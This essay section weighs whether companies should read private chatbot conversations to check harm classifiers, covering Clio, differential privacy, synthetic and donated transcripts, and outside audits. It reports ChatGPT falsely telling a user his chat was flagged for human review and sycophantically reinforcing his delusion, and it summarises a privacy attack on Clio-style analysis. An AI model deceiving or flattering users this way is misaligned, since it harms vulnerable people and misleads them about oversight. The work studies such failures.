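Tamkin and colleagues make the fullest case against having staff read conversations in their paper on Clio. They cite the strain on reviewers, the volume of messages and the sensitive information that users share. A language model flagged about 10% of a sample of 5,000 conversations as containing details that could identify a person or a particular organisation.

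Their remaining reason is that data on how people use an assistant would help its competitors, so companies are under pressure not to publish any. If a company also had to let staff read private chats before it could release a figure, it might well decide not to release it. Letting staff read chats could also reduce users' trust. Tamkin and colleagues worry that some users will find even Clio invasive. Users would probably mind a human reader more, and those who stopped confiding in the assistant would lose whatever help it gave them.

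The resulting argument is that the classifier has to stay unchecked, because nobody can check it without reading conversations, and reading private conversations wrongs the people who wrote them.

The volume of messages and the strain on reviewers add little to this argument, because the least demanding design in the previous section needs about 11,500 conversations, most of which would be about homework, code or recipes. The commercial reason is stronger, but it is also a reason to be wary of the figures companies publish. In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu quotes Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. If nobody may check the classifier, outsiders can't tell whether a low figure comes from a safe product or from a classifier prompt that undercounts harm.

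### Whether reading conversations wrongs users

The companies allow staff to read conversations in some circumstances. When Clio finds a suspicious pattern, a few designated members of Anthropic's Trust and Safety team may read the flagged conversations in a secure environment. Tamkin and colleagues add that a small number of employees can access conversations for limited purposes, such as enforcing the usage policy or "auditing safety infrastructure". Checking a harm classifier could plausibly count as such an audit, and Anthropic's staff did read 200 conversations to validate Clio. OpenAI announced in August 2025 that it would send conversations to human reviewers when a user indicated a risk of physical harm, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*.

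A company could reply that these reviewers have a reason to read each conversation, because something in it suggested danger or abuse. Almost everyone in a random sample has given no such reason. This difference is real, but it depends on the flags being right. The classifier in earlier examples has a precision of 47% for a harm that affects one conversation in a thousand, so more than half of the conversations it flags are harmless.

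Checking the classifier can therefore reduce the total amount of reading. Suppose an assistant has 100 million conversations a day, this classifier flags 190,000 of them, and staff read one in a hundred of those flagged. Staff would then read about 1,000 harmless private conversations a day. If a check of 11,500 conversations helped the company halve the false positive rate, staff would read about 500 fewer a day, and after 23 days they would have avoided reading as many conversations as the check required.

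Some users also want a person to read what happened to them. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*, describes the case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner. Over 300 hours, ChatGPT convinced Brooks he had discovered a mathematical formula on which the fate of the world depended. When he began to doubt this, ChatGPT falsely told him it had flagged the conversation for human review. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support staff several times and included excerpts. According to Adler, who studied the whole transcript, their replies were mostly generic, and some gave advice on personalisation settings.

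One case doesn't show what most users want. But if the wrong lies in reading without permission, a company can ask for permission.

### How private the automated analysis is

The argument also assumes that automated analysis protects privacy well. Clio's protection comes mostly from language models, which leave private details out of the summaries and delete any cluster description that still contains them. Tamkin and colleagues used another language model to check for private information and found it in about 10% of raw conversations, 1.5% of summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions.

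This auditing model was 98% accurate on 1,237 test cases. Models and staff made the private cases in that test by inserting invented personal details into descriptions, and real leaks may be harder to recognise than invented ones.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed that these protections can fail even when combined. They built their own version of Clio and ran it on invented medical conversations mixed with real ones from WildChat. An attacker who could add conversations to the data, and who knew a user's age, gender and one symptom, could identify the user's disease from Clio's output in 39% of cases, compared with 22% by guessing from those three facts alone. With some other models and more background knowledge, the attack succeeded almost every time. A language model that audited the output missed even major leaks.

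The attack weakened when the system analysed more than 100,000 conversations together. Annamalai and colleagues did not test it on Anthropic's own system. Anthropic's largest published analyses covered a million conversations or more, so they are probably much safer than a small run. But automated analysis still carries some privacy risk, so the choice is between different risks.

Google researchers have developed a method with a mathematical guarantee. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, describe a system based on differential privacy, which limits how much any one user's data can change the output:

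P(output if the user is included) ≤ e^ε × P(output if the user is left out).

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1, including a user's data can make any given output at most about 10.5% more likely. Google's system adds random noise when it groups conversations and when it counts the keywords in each group. The language model that then describes each group receives only the common keywords, so it can't reveal other details from the conversations.

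When Knop and Liu strengthened the privacy guarantee by lowering ε, the system produced fewer and less precise groups and covered fewer topics. In a separate test, an attacker trying to tell whether a particular conversation was in the data scored 0.53 against this system and 0.58 against a simple system without the guarantee, where random guessing would score 0.5. Google had modelled the simple system on Clio, so the 0.58 doesn't measure how well Clio itself protects users.

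The loss of detail matters much less for a prevalence figure, which is a count. If each user can add at most one to the count, a standard way to meet the guarantee is to add random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4/ε. Suppose a classifier flags 1,500 of a million users. At ε = 0.1, the noise would typically be about 14 users, or 1% of the count. A company could publish the results of a human check in the same way, such as the number of flags that reviewers judged wrong.

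Differential privacy protects users from people who see the published numbers, but not from a reviewer who reads their conversations. It also doesn't affect whether the classifier's labels are correct.

### Ways to check without reading ordinary conversations

A company needs to read private conversations to find some classifier errors but not others. People are free to read several other kinds of text, and each can reveal some errors.

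Conversations that users submit through a feedback button contain real language and real problems, so staff can use them to check whether the classifier follows its definition, but not to measure its error rates in ordinary traffic.

Anyone can label public collections of conversations and check other people's labels, but what users ask for varies between collections. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on two of them, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from a website for comparing models. A large share of WildChat was requests to write prompts for an image generator. LMSYS-Chat-1M contained more attempts to test what the models would do, including a large cluster of requests for extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content. Testing a classifier on WildChat would probably show whether it mistakes fiction for a crisis. Neither collection is a good place to find people who have confided in the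 same assistant for months. Much of the text also comes from old models, so it can't show whether the classifier misses the subtler failures of new ones.

#### Synthetic conversations

A company can also have a language model write the test conversations. The company then knows the intended label of every conversation and can produce as many examples of a rare harm as it needs, without using anyone's private text.

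Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio in this way. They chose 20 ordinary topics, such as financial planning, and had Claude divide each into narrower subjects and write conversations about them in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of the 19,476 conversations to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, and its accuracy was above 92% in every language. On another 19,488 conversations about 18 worrying topics, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the fall partly to overlap between topics and partly to Claude's evasiveness, which affected both the analysis and the quality of the test conversations.

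These results are good evidence that the pipeline works in every language tested, but much weaker evidence that it can count harms accurately. The test measured whether Clio could recognise topics that each made up about a twentieth of the data. An error rate of 6% distorts figures of that size only slightly, but if a harm affected one conversation in a thousand, the errors would far outnumber the real cases.

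Synthetic conversations are also a poor test for errors shared by the classifier and the model that writes them. If that model hasn't learned that people hint at suicide in a certain way, it won't include such hints, and the test won't show whether a classifier from the same model family misses them. A model that avoids upsetting material may also write crises that are milder than real ones.

Clinicians can fill some of these gaps by writing cases themselves. They have met people who hide their intentions, and they can write pairs of conversations that differ in one important respect, such as a novelist's question about overdoses and a similar question from someone at risk. Failures on such cases can reveal blind spots that the classifier and the monitored model share. But clinicians choose difficult or instructive cases, so their test can't show how often each kind occurs or how many ordinary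 conversations the classifier would wrongly flag.

#### Donated transcripts

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals* analyses 391,562 messages from the chat logs of nineteen people who had suffered psychological harm. They or their families agreed to share the logs with the researchers. Gemini 3 Flash labelled the messages for 28 kinds of behaviour, such as a chatbot claiming to have feelings. For each kind, people then labelled ten messages the model had flagged and ten random ones, without seeing the model's answers.

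The model matched the majority of the human labellers on 77.9% of these 560 messages. Its kappa with them was 0.57, close to the labellers' kappa of 0.61 with each other. For one label, chatbots that misrepresent their own abilities, the model's agreement was only 0.08. Without human labels, the researchers could not have known that the model did much worse on this label than on the others.

Donors can also provide evidence that isn't in the transcripts. Journalists had investigated and confirmed some of the events described in the logs, and the researchers interviewed many of the donors for another study. Donated transcripts can therefore help detect construct mismatch, which a company couldn't do by reading a random sample of its own conversations.

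The weakness is that donors choose themselves. To take part, people had to be willing and able to report that a chatbot had harmed them, and many came from a support group. Sharma and colleagues found in their study of Claude that most users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still held it, and such users have no reason to join a support group.

This can mislead. For example, suppose an assistant has given 10,000 users a false belief. Users who later realise the belief is false often say so in the chat, which makes their conversations easy to flag.

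| | Realised that the belief was false | Still hold the belief | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed users | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmed users whom the classifier flags | 1,800 (90%) | 3,200 (40%) | 5,000 (50%) |
| Donors | 200 | 40 | 240 |
| Donors whom the classifier flags | 180 | 16 | 196 (82%) |

One in ten of the users who realised they had been harmed donates a transcript. Among the others, one in 200 does, perhaps after a relative persuades them. From these transcripts, the company would measure a recall of 82% when the true figure is 50%. If it used 82% to correct its count of 5,000 flagged users, it would estimate about 6,100 harmed users instead of 10,000. More donors would make the estimate of recall more precise but would not bring it closer to 50%.

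It can be hard to predict how donors will differ from other users. In the donated logs, the researchers confirmed 69 messages that expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or 0.018% of all messages. OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT as a whole is higher, at 0.05%, even though all the donors had reported serious harm. The figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI also counted implicit signs and the researchers set a strict threshold to avoid false positives. The researchers also kept only logs that showed signs of delusions, and there is no reason to expect these to be typical of logs from people who are suicidal.

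A company could reduce this bias by inviting a random sample of users to share a week of conversations, without mentioning harm in the invitation. It could then run the classifier on everyone invited and compare the flag rates of those who agreed and those who refused, without anyone reading the refusers' conversations. If the classifier flagged 0.30% of the volunteers' conversations and 0.15% of the refusers', the company could give the volunteers' flagged conversations half as much weight.

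Checking the classifier on volunteers' conversations works if flagged conversations from volunteers are as likely to be harmful as flagged conversations from people who refused, and the same is true of unflagged conversations. The company can't test that assumption. People with the most to hide may refuse even when the classifier gives their conversations the same label as volunteers' conversations.

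#### Surveys linked to labels

Phang and colleagues linked survey responses to internal account identifiers to compare classifier labels with users' own answers without anyone reading a conversation. A survey can show whether a label is related to how people feel, but when a label and an answer disagree, it can't show whether the classifier misread the conversation or the conversation gave no sign of the feeling.

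Surveys have the same problem with volunteers, and they also involve some loss of privacy. If a company can link an answer about suicidal thoughts to an account, that answer may be more sensitive than most conversations a reviewer would see in a random sample.

#### A small sample in a secure setting

Each of these methods either leaves out people who would never volunteer or relies on text that nobody wrote in a real crisis. Only a random sample of live conversations can give the classifier's error rates on the data behind a published figure. A company could remove names and other obvious identifiers, let a few trained reviewers read the sample on machines that block copying, record every access, and release only the counts.

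The intrusion per user would be very small. With 100 million conversations a day, a check of 11,500 conversations every three months would give the average conversation about a 1 in 780,000 chance of being read. The chance would be about 1 in 17,000 for a flagged conversation under the previous section's design, which samples flagged conversations more heavily. Removing identifiers doesn't always protect users, since the story they tell can reveal who they are. A company could let users opt out, but this would bring back some of the volunteer bias.

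The second premise is therefore right that someone must read ordinary conversations to measure how often a classifier is wrong on ordinary traffic. But they need to read only a small number, and a company that refuses to read any can still find many errors with checks that need only public, synthetic or donated text. The argument is a good reason to read few conversations, under strict rules, but not to skip those checks.

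### What outsiders can check

If a company publishes its classifier's prompts, outsiders can examine the definition and run the classifier on their own text. OpenAI has published the prompts for the affective-use classifiers and for a later, expanded set.

Adler ran Brooks's transcript through classifiers that OpenAI had released with this research. Futurism reported that they flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming his uniqueness. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect ChatGPT over-validating Brooks, but that the signal was disconnected from the rest of its safety work. OpenAI replied that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

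The test shows that an outsider with a donated transcript could use OpenAI's own tools to flag a conversation that had gone badly wrong. It doesn't show how accurate those tools are, because Adler chose the transcript knowing how the conversation had ended. The result would mean little if the same classifiers also found unwavering agreement in 80% of messages about holiday plans. Running them on a few hundred long, uneventful conversations would show how often they flag ordinary messages.

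*Characterizing Delusional Spirals* has the same gap. The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages to the 19 users, but the researchers' definition of sycophancy includes summarising what the user has said, which a chatbot may also do in a healthy conversation. The researchers had no comparison group and stress that their labels describe these logs and can't identify delusional conversations in general.

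Outsiders can test a published classifier on text they have. They can show that it misses known cases, that its definition is too broad, or that another model gives different labels with the same prompt. They can't reproduce a prevalence figure, because they don't have the company's conversations. For OpenAI's October 2025 estimates, they don't have the prompt either. Georgetown Law (2025) criticised OpenAI for not describing in detail how it identified problematic exchanges and for not committing to update the figures regularly.

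The outside groups that used Anthropic's tool in 2026 could ask their own questions about real Claude conversations, but they could not read the conversations to check the answers. A company could let outside researchers add donated or clinician-written conversations with known labels to the data its classifier processes, and then report how many the system flagged. This would test the whole production system, including any screening step, without revealing users' private conversations. It would measure recall on the cases supplied, but not the false positive rate among real users. To measure that rate, an independent reviewer would have to label a random sample of real conversations inside the secure setting.

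*Characterizing Delusional Spirals* recommends that companies share anonymised records of harmful and borderline conversations with independent researchers through secure repositories. Researchers could then test classifiers on far more people than the 19 the paper studied. But a repository would contain only cases that a user, a reviewer or a classifier had already noticed, so it could not show how many others had gone unnoticed.
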